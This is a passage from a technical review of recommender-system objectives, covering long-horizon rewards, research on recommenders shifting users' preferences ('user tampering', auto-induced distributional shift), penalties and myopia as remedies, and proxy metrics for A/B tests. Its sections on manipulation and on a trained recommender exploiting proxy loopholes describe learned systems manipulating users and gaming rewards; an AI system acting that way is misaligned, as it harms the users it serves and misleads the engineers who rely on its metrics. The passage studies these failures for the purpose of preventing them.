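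Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the platform removed the boost. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender went on to show them more of that content.

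The random assignment makes the rise in use convincing, but the explanation is less certain because it depends on patterns in what users watched and what the system showed them afterwards. If the explanation is right, the campaign got the recommender out of a failed search of the kind described earlier, but also caused viewers to lose sleep.

An ordinary A/B test may not reveal this kind of learning. If 1% of users receive a new version and the recommender trains on everyone's data, 99% of that data still comes from users of the old version. Effects that depend on retraining may appear only after the company launches the change to everyone.

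## Does a longer horizon give the system a reason to manipulate users?

The sleep campaign changed the data that a recommender had about its viewers. Recommendations may also change the viewers themselves, and some researchers worry that a system with a long-horizon reward will learn to cause such changes because they pay. The argument has four steps:

1. Recommendations can change what users want.
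2. Some of the changed users are easier to satisfy or to keep.
3. A system with a long-horizon reward therefore earns more by causing those changes.
4. So lengthening the horizon to escape one trap can create another.

A recommender can change users' behaviour without manipulating them. Pinterest rewards its recommender for new uses of the app, and Zhang and colleagues describe a long-term Spotify system meant to form listening habits. Most users would probably not object to either aim. Manipulation becomes a concern when a system changes users in ways they would have rejected beforehand.

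### Can recommendations change what people want?

The best recent evidence from real users concerns political opinions. In a randomised experiment in the summer of 2023, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

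Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was off. This may also be why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020, which only switched ranking off, found no effect on political attitudes.

So the first premise holds, at least for some opinions on one platform. But X's 2023 formula was myopic, so the experiment shows that ranking can change people's opinions without a long horizon. It provides no evidence that the change increased the system's reward.

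Changes in behaviour are weaker evidence of changed tastes than changes in survey answers. Luo and colleagues explain the lasting rise in viewing after the sleep campaign by saying that the recommender detected an existing taste for celebrity videos, though the rise could look like a new taste.

### Are changed users easier to please?

A recommender that must predict clicks can do better by making better predictions or by ending up with more predictable users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls the second route auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The mix of users may change, as when inflammatory news drives away moderate readers, or individual users may change, as when people find a false story more believable after seeing it. Some of these shifts are welcome,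 as when a collision alarm changes its own data by making drivers brake.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, work out how far this could go if people's tastes move towards what they like and away from what they dislike. Their model gives each user an affinity c for each item, between −1 and 1, and a step size η that sets how quickly tastes move. If the system shows one item over and over, the affinity after t showings satisfies:

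1/cₜ² − 1 = (1/c₀² − 1) / (1 + η)²ᵗ

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so c approaches 1 for any item that the user liked even slightly at the start. With η = 0.1 and a starting affinity of 0.3, the affinity is 0.63 after ten showings, 0.90 after twenty and 0.98 after thirty. The system can therefore please the user very easily by finding something they mildly like and showing it repeatedly.

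A system can manipulate users without a long horizon. In a model where each showing moves the user's tastes closer to the item shown, a myopic system that always shows the item the user likes most will keep showing the same one. Planning ahead adds very little in this model.

The model leaves out boredom, which works in the opposite direction. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire of very similar recommendations. Where boredom dominates, repetition makes users harder to please. The closest evidence from real platforms is Spotify's success with podcast habits and the gains from new uses in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. These results support the second premise for fairly harmless changes, but they are not evidence that polarised or compulsive users are more profitable.

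### When does influence pay?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, a user who does not want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them has a total of −100 after one recommendation, 0 after two and +100 after three. If leaving Bob alone gives a total of 0, converting him gives a higher total from the third recommendation onwards. Over an unlimited future, it does so whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5.

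They also prove a general version. Suppose a user can be in one of two states of mind, one action moves them permanently from the first to the second, and the best average reward per step is higher in the second. If the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy makes the switch, because switching gives up a fixed amount of reward while the gain grows with each further step.

The theorem assumes the first two premises and derives the third, so it can't show how many real users are like Bob. Real changes of mind are also rarely certain or permanent.

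A longer horizon can also remove a reason to influence people. For example, only a system that counts later rewards has a reason to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues add that some kinds of influence take many steps, so a system with a short horizon can't learn them. Lengthening the horizon thus discourages influence that reduces later rewards and encourages influence that increases them. The fourth premise can be true, but which effect is larger depends on the product.

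### User tampering

A learner might still fail to find a way of changing people that increases its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested this on simulated users. They use "user tampering" to mean that a recommender shifts a user's opinions in order to get more engagement later. To detect it, they compare the system's policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies ever choose differently, the system is exploiting tampering.

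The simulation has five users and three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. Each user has a probability of clicking on articles from each source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.1 for the other two. Showing partisan users an article from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a probability of 0.75. The system makes 30 recommendations to each user and uses Q-learning, a standard learning method that estimates the long-run value of every choice.

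Showing the strong left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks. If 15 left-wing recommendations are still to come, showing the article increases total expected clicks as long as it raises the later click rate by more than 0.02, but if only one is to come, it would have to raise the rate by more than 0.3.

The system learned a three-phase strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mainly right-wing articles, even though these users rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it collected clicks by showing left-wing articles to the same users, who were now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not polarise the centrist user, because the simulation gave it no way to do so. It used the same strategy on four users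 it had not been trained on.

These results depend on a polarisation rule that Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote into the simulation. They based it on field research but call it greatly simplified. They also found that a crude policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the best source so far, earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because the learner kept converging on tampering even though a safer policy did about as well. It could equally mean that tampering added little reward. The comparison can't settle which reading is right, because ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, so the crude policy polarises people too.

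### Penalising changes in preference

If the reward encourages unwanted changes, one remedy is to penalise the system for them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this before a new policy reaches any users.

They first train a model on past recommendations and choices. The model estimates each user's current preferences and how these will move after the next recommendation. Running it forward under a new policy gives a forecast of what the users would come to want. Running it forward under a recommender that picks items at random gives a benchmark, which Carroll and colleagues call the natural preference shift. The reward for a recommendation then has three parts:

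reward = value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under benchmark preferences

A system that turns Bob into a believer still scores well on the first part, but it loses on the other two.

The team tested the method on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when they had certain tastes, which gave the system a reason to push users towards the more predictable tastes. The table shows average totals for each kind of system.

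| System | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under benchmark preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first two rows test the third premise most directly. Lengthening the horizon raised engagement by 31%, and by the end users were choosing things their earlier selves would on balance have disliked. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less. However, Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, and they say not all real settings will be like this.

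The penalty worked, but it cut engagement under the long horizon by 30%, to below the level of the plain myopic system. The gains in the last two columns are expected, because the penalised system trained on exactly those measures.

On a real platform, nobody can observe preferences directly, so the penalty would have to rely on the learned model. In the simulation, the model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it underestimated the damage. For the unpenalised long-horizon system, it estimated a value of 1.28 under initial preferences, when the true value was −0.08, and 2.05 under benchmark preferences, when the true value was −1.09. An engineer who trusted these estimates would have thought the system mildly good by both standards.

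#### What counts as the natural course?

Choosing the benchmark is harder than the estimation. Suppose that the value of jazz to a listener has grown from 0.2 to 0.6 under the current recommender and would have reached 0.3 under a random one, while pop is worth 0.5 throughout. Adding the current, initial and random-recommender values gives jazz 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1 and pop 1.5, so the penalised system plays pop to someone who now prefers jazz. If jazz were replaced with conspiracy videos, the formula would give the same result, but it would look like protection.

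A random feed is also an odd stand-in for having no recommender, because it shapes tastes too. If most of a platform's stock is clips, random selection shows mostly clips. Using initial preferences alone avoids that problem but counts every later change of mind as harm. It also protects whatever preferences the person had when measurement began, and for Bob that might be after his conversion.

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including the initial and natural benchmarks, and found a flaw in each. Some encourage unwanted influence, and others make the system too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the user, before and after any change, would rate it at least as highly as inaction. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition.

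*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) instead treats preferences as a "delicate" part of the world and trains the system only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through them. The system then has no incentive to change preferences or to preserve them. This would suit the jazz listener better than a penalty, but it still requires a model of what would have happened if the recommendation had not affected the person's tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans make a related objection to rewarding a system according to a fixed model of someone's tastes. A user who became interested in politics for their own reasons would continue to see very little of it.

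### Keeping the system short-sighted on purpose

Making a system deliberately myopic does not require a benchmark. A system with γ = 0 counts only immediate reward, so it has no reason to give any up to change its users. Krueger and colleagues describe this as hiding an incentive, because changing users would still improve the system's performance, but its training does not link that improvement to the actions that caused it.

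The hidden incentive may start to influence the system's behaviour. Krueger and colleagues test this with a small game in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward in the current round and raises it in the next.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, whatever the agent did in the previous one. But always defecting earns −0.5 a round, while always cooperating earns 0. A myopic agent should defect, and simple learners with a discount factor (γ) of 0 nearly always did. The team then added an outer loop that trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents now often learned to cooperate, even though each still had γ = 0, because the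 outer loop selected for the long-run benefit that the discount factor was supposed to exclude.

The team repeated the comparison in a simulated news service where each recommendation increases a reader's interest in its topic and affects whether they keep using the service. The outer loop made predictions more accurate but also made readers' interests drift faster and further. Rotating the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the later effects of its own actions, fixed the problem in the game but not in the news service.

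A/B testing adds an outer loop around training. A company may train its ranker only on immediate reactions but run thousands of A/B tests a year and keep the versions that retain the most users. If some versions retain users by changing their preferences, the company will tend to select those versions, whatever the discount factor γ is. This selection is much weaker than training because each test yields only one comparison, and no published study seems to have measured its effect on users' preferences.

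Another objection to deliberate myopia is that short-sighted systems change people too, as happened in the 2022 simulation and with real users under X's formula. Myopia still helps because it stops the system from searching for profitable changes, and a side effect is unlikely to be as well aimed as a strategy that profiles users first. But a myopic system also has no reason to avoid changes that harm people later, and it gives up benefits like those Spotify found by looking 60 days ahead. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise in which the part of the system that serves the user's own interests stays short-sighted, while parts that represent creators or society plan ahead.

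The simulations show that a learner with a long horizon can find and use a way of changing people when one exists. On real platforms, some evidence shows that ranking changes some opinions, and separate evidence shows that long horizons raise retention. An experiment connecting the two would have to vary the horizon and then measure what users want. No such experiment appears to have been published.

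### What should the long-run objective be?

Much of the danger of manipulation comes from what the system maximises over its long horizon. If it maximises retention, it gets the same reward for a visit whether the person was glad to come or couldn't stop themselves.

Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model this conflict within simulated users. Each user values an action in two ways, by habit and by considering its consequences:

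value = β × considered value + (1 − β) × habitual value

Suppose opening the app has a considered value of −2 and a habitual value of 5, while going for a walk has values of 3 and 1. A person who gives considered value a weight of β = 0.3 opens the app, which scores 2.9 against 1.6 for the walk. A person with β = 0.7 goes for the walk, which scores 2.4 against 0.1 for the app. A retention reward would count the first person as satisfied, even though the considered value of opening the app is negative.

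In simulations by Livella and colleagues, a recommender that maximised engagement led most users to addiction-like behaviour when most of the content was habit-forming. When most of it was not, users gradually left for healthier activities. The researchers then added a second module rewarded for keeping sessions short. This reduced addiction-like use, but many users eventually left altogether, which few companies would accept. Letting both modules learn from every interaction produced more stable, moderate use. The users and their weaknesses are entirely synthetic, so the result justifies trying the design but doesn't show that it helps people.

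*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines whether users can correct the system themselves if they decide sensibly whether to start watching but impulsively how long to go on. If a tempting item holds someone for 20 minutes and a worthwhile one for 10, the tempting item produces more engagement unless they refuse it more than half the time. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that only users who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile, and that the rest end up serving the algorithm's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to reject an item, greatly reduces how far ahead users need to look.

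This result favours the Knight-Georgetown Institute's proposal to aim for considered preferences, meaning what people want when they stop to think. The institute regards explicit settings and controls as the best evidence of these preferences. Where such settings are missing, it suggests using the accounts people follow, surveys, or predictions based on survey answers. It treats regret and loss of self-control as warning signs that a platform is failing its users.

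| Target | What it records | How a system could score well and still serve users badly |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whether people come back | By creating habits they would rather not have |
| Considered preferences | What people say they want on reflection | By changing what they want before they say it |
| Reported regret | Whether people wish they had spent the time differently | By lowering their expectations, or driving away the regretful before the survey |

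Considered preferences are the closest of the three to what users value, but few people use controls, and the substitutes are flawed. One substitute is the set of accounts someone follows, which seem deliberately chosen, but in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment the ranked feed changed whom people followed. A platform that trained on those follows would be treating the effects of its own ranking as the user's preferences.

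Regret is less suitable as a reward, since a system could reduce it to zero by recommending nothing that anyone cares about. It is more useful as the outside check that the institute proposes. If a recommender never trains on the survey answers, training does not reward it for changing them. That protection weakens if the company starts using regret scores to choose between versions, because the survey then becomes part of the outer loop.

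## Can a short experiment predict the long-run effect?

A company that chooses between two versions of a recommender after a two-week test is implicitly forecasting how they will perform over the following months. A surrogate index makes this forecast explicit by predicting the long-run outcome from several short-run measures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows when such a prediction is correct.

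### The surrogate index

The method combines two sets of data. The experiment records which version each user had and what they did in the first weeks. Historical data on other users record the same early behaviour and also the long-run outcome. The calculation has three steps:

1. In the historical data, fit a model that predicts the long-run outcome from early behaviour and from characteristics that users had beforehand.
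2. Use the model to predict the outcome for every user in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

With a linear model, this reduces to:

predicted long-run effect = γ₁τ₁ + γ₂τ₂ + … = Σ γᵢτᵢ

Here τᵢ is the experiment's effect on short-run measure i, and γᵢ is that measure's coefficient in the historical model. Suppose each extra visit in the first two weeks is associated with 3 extra visits over the next six months, and each extra save with 0.5 extra visits. A new ranking that adds 0.02 visits and removes 0.04 saves per user in the first two weeks is then predicted to add 3 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.04 visits per user over the next six months.

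Random assignment takes care of the τs. The γs are valid only under three further conditions:

- No hidden common cause affects both early behaviour and the long-run outcome.
- The new version affects the long-run outcome only through the short-run measures.
- The relation in the historical data also holds for the users in the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues combine the first two into an assumption called surrogacy, and call the third comparability. Researchers cannot test either assumption with the two datasets, because no user's record contains the version, the early behaviour and the long-run outcome together.

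If part of the effect takes another route, the index misses it. The size of the error is:

missing effect = average of d × ρ(1 − ρ) / [q(1 − q)]

Here d is the new version's effect on the long-run outcome among users with the same early behaviour, q is the share of all users who have the new version, and ρ is the share among users with that early behaviour. If early behaviour is nearly enough to identify which version a user had, ρ is close to 0 or 1 and the error is small. But most ranking changes shift behaviour by less than 1%, so ρ stays close to q, the fraction is about 1, and the index misses nearly all of d.

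A permanent change to a ranking is likely to affect long-run outcomes in ways that short-term behaviour doesn't capture. Two people may behave identically for two weeks, but one of them will keep receiving the new recommendations for months. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* therefore includes the version each user was assigned as an input to the prediction. This approach outperformed existing methods on two WeChat experiments, each with more than a million users.

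Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, that they already knew had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set that result aside, fitted the index to data from three other places, and applied it to Riverside's early results.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
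| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The early effect was nearly twice the nine-year average because the programme's benefit faded. The index could correct for this with six quarters of data, but not with one. The correction depended heavily on the assumptions. Without surrogacy, the same six quarters are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Comparability did not hold exactly, since a check against the full data found a small but statistically significant difference between Riverside and the other places.

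### When the proxy rises and the outcome falls

In the surrogate paradox, a proxy correlates positively with the outcome, yet a change that raises the proxy lowers the outcome. Suppose half of an app's users have plenty of free time and half have little. Free time increases both clicking and returning, but clicking itself does not affect returning. A new ranking promotes clickbait. Each user clicks one more time per week but, out of disappointment, returns on one fewer day over the next two months.

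| | Clicks a week, old ranking | Return days, old ranking | Clicks a week, new ranking | Return days, new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of free time | 10 | 20 | 11 | 19 |
| Little free time | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Average | 7 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

Under the old ranking, six more clicks are associated with twelve more return days, so a model fitted to these data gives each click a coefficient of 2. The model predicts that the new ranking will add two return days, but the new ranking removes one. The correlation is just as strong under the new ranking, so an analyst who rechecked it after launch would find nothing wrong.

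Two conditions fail in this example because clicks do not capture the effect of disappointment, and free time is a hidden common cause. Adding more measures can help with the first problem. In an example from Athey and colleagues, an index that predicts purchases from clicks on informative advertisements will overrate a clickbait advertisement, but less so if the index also includes time spent on the seller's website.

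Measuring disappointment would not remove the influence of free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that hidden common causes can make surrogacy fail even when the whole effect passes through the short-run measures. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to such cases. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how much the estimate depends on surrogacy.

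### The short-run version of the outcome

The simplest proxy for long-run retention is retention so far. The experts Sigerson and colleagues brought together often found it hard to beat, at least when they judged a proxy by whether it led to the right launch decision. That is an easier test than predicting the size of the effect.

The main evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared forecasts from 14 days of data with 63-day results at Netflix. Their forecast used only each member's daily values of the outcome itself over those 14 days. Some of the agreement between forecast and result is automatic, because the same 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average.

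Faster testing could make up for the 35% of qualifying versions that the forecast missed. Netflix would need about 1/0.65 = 1.54 times as many tests to find the same number, and the shorter cycle could allow up to four times as many. This assumes that engineers have enough equally good ideas to test.

Sigerson and colleagues list cases where the short-run outcome works poorly. Monthly activity has no obvious equivalent in a two-week test, and travel bookings are too infrequent to count over a few weeks. Early reactions to a new product may also be a poor predictor of later use.

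Even when a short experiment gets the direction of an effect right, its estimate of the size can be badly wrong. The Pandora advertising experiment mentioned earlier ran for 21 months with almost 35 million listeners. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) report that the loss of listening took 12 to 15 months to level off and ended up about three times as large as a month-long test would have found.

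### Models fitted to observational data

The Pandora team used the same experiment to check observational methods. Random assignment showed that more advertising led more people to buy the ad-free subscription. Models fitted to the ordinary variation in advertising between listeners suggested instead that more advertising reduced subscriptions. They also overstated how much it reduced listening.

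The ordinary variation in how many advertisements people hear is misleading because advertisers pay to reach particular ages and cities, so people who hear many advertisements differ from people who hear few. Detailed controls, repeated observations of the same listeners and other standard corrections did not reliably remove the bias. Goli and colleagues did not test a surrogate index, but an index fitted to observational data gets its coefficients from a similar comparison, between people who click a lot and people who click a little.

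A biased index may still lead to good decisions. Two organisations at the workshop reported that effects on their observational indices correlated strongly with effects on long-run outcomes. However, most companies run too few long tests to detect when an index fails. An index's confidence intervals can also be too narrow, because predicted outcomes vary less than real ones and the intervals do not account for the possibility that the model is wrong.

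### Noise that looks like a relation

Analysts can try to work around hidden common causes by plotting each past experiment's measured effect on the proxy against its measured effect on the long-run outcome, and using the slope as the proxy's weight. Sigerson and colleagues warn that this produces a relation even among placebo tests, where both groups have the same version.

In the free-time example, suppose that by chance 51% of users in the placebo group have plenty of free time, compared with 50% in the other group. The placebo group averages 7.06 clicks and 14.12 return days, and the other group averages 7 and 14. The placebo therefore appears to add 0.06 clicks and 0.12 return days. If the placebo group had 49% instead, the placebo would appear to remove the same amounts. Across such draws, the apparent effects lie on a line with a slope of 2 return days per click, the same false coefficient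 as in the observational data.

In real tests, the slope mixes true effects with noise:

observed slope = (C + c) / (V + v)

C is the covariance between the true effects on the proxy and the outcome across tests, and V is the variance of the true effects on the proxy. The same quantities for the noise are c and v. If C = −0.5 and V = 1, the true slope is −0.5. With c = 2 and v = 1, the observed slope is (−0.5 + 2) / (1 + 1) = +0.75, which has the wrong sign. Larger tests help because c and v shrink as the number of users grows, but adding more tests of the same size does not.

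Another remedy is to split each test's users at random into two halves, each with its own treatment and control groups. The true effect is the same in both halves but the noise is independent, so comparing the outcome effect from one half with the proxy effect from the other removes c.

The remaining noise in the proxy still pulls the slope towards zero. Each half has half as many users, so v doubles to 2 and the slope is −0.5 / (1 + 2) = −0.17. If the analyst also estimates V from the covariance between the two halves' proxy effects, v drops out too and the slope is −0.5 on average.

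Splitting does not make old tests relevant to new ones. Weights learned from notification tests can be very misleading when applied to ranking tests. A company also needs at least as many long tests as it has weights to estimate.

### Choosing weights from past tests

A good proxy has to track the north star and also respond clearly enough to show up in a short test. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two requirements in one number, the correlation between the proxy's estimated effect and the true long-run effect:

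quality = alignment / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

Alignment is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the north star. Suppose that in a small test, return visits have an alignment of 0.9 and a variance ratio of 15, while clicks have an alignment of 0.5 and a ratio of 0.44. Return visits then have a quality of 0.9/√(1 + 15) = 0.23 and clicks 0.5/√(1 + 0.44) = 0.42, so clicks are the better proxy. A test with 100 times as many users divides both variance ratios by 100. This raises the quality of return visits to 0.84 and that of clicks to 0.50, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

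To combine several proxies, Tripuraneni and colleagues choose the weights that maximise the quality of the weighted sum. The mathematics is the same as for choosing investments with the highest return for their risk, and two proxies that move together do not both get a large weight. They estimate alignment with a model that separates true effects from noise, which matters because the noise in many of their proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-run outcome.

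The evaluation of the method used 307 tests of an industrial recommender, with separate tests for fitting and scoring. The agreement score counts tests where the proxy and the north star both moved significantly in the same direction, subtracts those where they moved in opposite directions, and rescales the result.

| Metric | Share of tests with a significant result | Agreement score | Quality |
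|---|---|---|---|
| New weighted sum | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Earlier method's weighted sum | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Proxy 1 alone | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Proxy 2 alone | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Proxy 3 alone | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

A quality of 0.302 is modest. If effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the proxy's estimated effect has the same sign as the true long-run effect about 60% of the time (1/2 + arcsin(0.302)/π), compared with 59% for the earlier method. The proxy is more useful than this percentage alone would indicate, because many of these tests have effects so small that a wrong sign does little harm, and companies normally launch only after a significant result.

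In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) measure a proxy metric's sensitivity and direction separately. Sensitivity is the share of past tests in which the metric moved significantly, and direction is the correlation between its short-run effects and the later effects on the north star metric. They find the weighted sums of metrics for which neither measure can improve without the other getting worse, and leave the company to choose among them.

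The Google team fitted its proxy to about 300 tests and checked it on more than 500 later ones. The proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-run north star metric. When the long-run north star moved significantly, the proxy also did so 72% of the time, compared with 40% for the short-run north star. The proxy and the long-run north star never moved significantly in opposite directions in these tests, and did so less than 1% of the time in other analyses. But the long-run north star was daily active users in the last week of a 30-day test, so these figures do not cover losses that take several months to appear.

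Rewarding sensitivity too strongly can select a proxy that gives statistically significant results in the wrong direction. *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests* criticises methods that maximise the average z-score, which is an effect divided by its standard error. Suppose engineers know the new version was better in two past tests. One metric has z-scores of 8 and −2, and another has 2.5 in both. These methods would choose the first because its average is higher, at 3, even though it shows a significant loss in one of the tests.

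The ShareChat researchers instead minimise the average p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable if the versions were equivalent. The first metric's average is about 0.49 and the second's is about 0.006, so the method chooses the second. On past tests, the learned metrics raised the chance of detecting a real difference by up to 78% alone and by up to 210% when combined with the north star metric.

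### Blending the proxy with the north star

Sometimes a company can observe its north star during the test, but the measurement is too noisy to rely on. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives a rule for combining the two estimates:

blended effect = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on north star

The approximately best weights are proportional to:

(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ

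Σ contains the variances and covariance of the true effects across past tests, and Ω contains those of the noise for a single user. n is the number of users in each group, z is the threshold for a significant result, and Γ lists the covariance of each metric's true effect with the north star's. The term with Ω penalises noisy metrics, but it shrinks as n grows and vanishes in an infinitely large test. All the weight then falls on the north star, because Γ is the north star's own column of Σ.

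Chou applied the rule to 15 Netflix tests with 50 new versions, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star metric. Clicks changed significantly in about 60% of the versions and plays in about 25%.

| Users in each group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million, the typical size | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | About 10% | About 90% |

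The blend had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every test size in the data. Using only clicks can become riskier as tests grow, because a larger test is more likely to detect a slight rise in clicks and lead to a launch even when the change does nothing for plays. In Chou's simulations, the rate of such false positives rose with sample size under the proxy-only rule unless the two metrics were perfectly aligned.

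The rule helps with noise but does not extend the period being measured, because Netflix observes both clicks and plays during the test. If extra plays now lead to fewer visits next year, a larger test will measure the extra plays more precisely but still miss the drop in visits.

### When the launch proxy becomes the training reward

A surrogate index built with a linear model is a weighted sum of behaviours, so engineers could easily use it as a reward. But an A/B test compares a few versions engineers built, while training searches a vast number of policies for any that raise the reward.

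Suppose one in 1,000 possible policies exploits a loophole that raises the proxy without improving retention, and raises it more than any policy that does improve retention. A company that tests 20 randomly chosen policies has about a 2% chance of including one that exploits a loophole, but a learner that searches 10,000 will almost certainly find one and select it. This can happen even if the proxy predicted retention well in every past test.

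One workshop participant gave an example of how a short-term metric can stop predicting a long-term one. In past tests, engagement at day 7 might predict engagement at day 60, because people who find a service useful are active on both days. A team could then raise the day-7 figure by sending a notification every seven days, without making the service more useful. Past tests contain no such schedule, so the team would not find the problem by splitting those tests or fitting the weights more carefully.

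A trained recommender could learn the same trick without anyone intending it. The proxy would then rise in the A/B test too, but that rise would be weaker evidence of a long-run gain, because training had selected the policy for raising the proxy. This may be why Jeunen and colleagues' learned metric rose on one platform without a measurable gain in retention, though the gain could also have been too small to detect.

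Training on a long-run proxy can also succeed. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares policies that decide which customers receive an intervention. A policy trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing approach, but one trained on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue did better. Such a policy chooses only who receives the intervention, so it has few ways to raise the index without raising long-run revenue. A recommender has more ways to exploit a proxy because it chooses among millions of items at every visit.

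Zito and colleagues report that some metrics at Google correlated with the north star but were too narrow to include in the launch proxy, so engineers added them to the machine-learning systems instead. The team then made several launches that improved users' long-term experience. Because the proxy left these metrics out, it remained a partly separate check on the systems. The team still refits the proxy every five to six months, and considers the best check on it to be a group of users who receive none of the launches it has been used to justify.

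## Which comparisons and ablations would show that a reward causes a trap?

Comparing users with a group that receives none of a company's launches can show that a year of work failed to raise retention, but not whether the reward was the cause. To show that it was, a research team has to build a version of the system that performs better in the long run and show that further training on the old reward does not achieve the same result. The team then has to identify which change to the reward produces the improvement. A fall in retention after a new reward launches is weaker evidence, since poor tuning or an unfinished training run could also explain it.

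### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Five choices could each be responsible.

| Factor | Baseline | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Reward form | Weighted sum with well-tuned weights | Learned model that uses the same signals |
| Training target | Engagement | Long-run proxy |
| Horizon | γ = 0 | Higher γ, such as 0.95 |
| Exploration | None | A small, fixed share of recommendations |
| Starting policy | Current production policy | A very different policy |

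Changing one of the five factors at a time takes six versions, including the baseline, while testing every combination takes 2⁵ = 32. Single changes come first because they are easier to interpret, but they cannot reveal a factor that helps only in combination with another.

The form of the reward and the training target need to be tested separately because companies tend to change them together, for example by replacing a sum of clicks with a model that predicts survey answers. Fitting a weighted sum to the same surveys would show whether any improvement came from the model or the surveys.

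Two baselines are essential. A well-tuned linear reward shows whether a learned reward offers anything that better weights would not. A myopic version of the same model, with γ = 0 and everything else unchanged, shows the effect of the planning horizon. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live YouTube test close to this second comparison. For three weeks, a model that estimated long-term engagement ran against the production model, which had the same network structure and inputs but maximised immediate engagement. The long-term model increased engagement time per session, though this is only weak evidence about retention.

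The YouTube team discounted rewards by elapsed time instead of by number of visits, which matters when comparing groups of users. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per day, a visit one week later keeps 48% of its value for every user. With γ = 0.9 per visit, it keeps 48% for someone who visits once a day but only 0.06% for someone who visits ten times a day.

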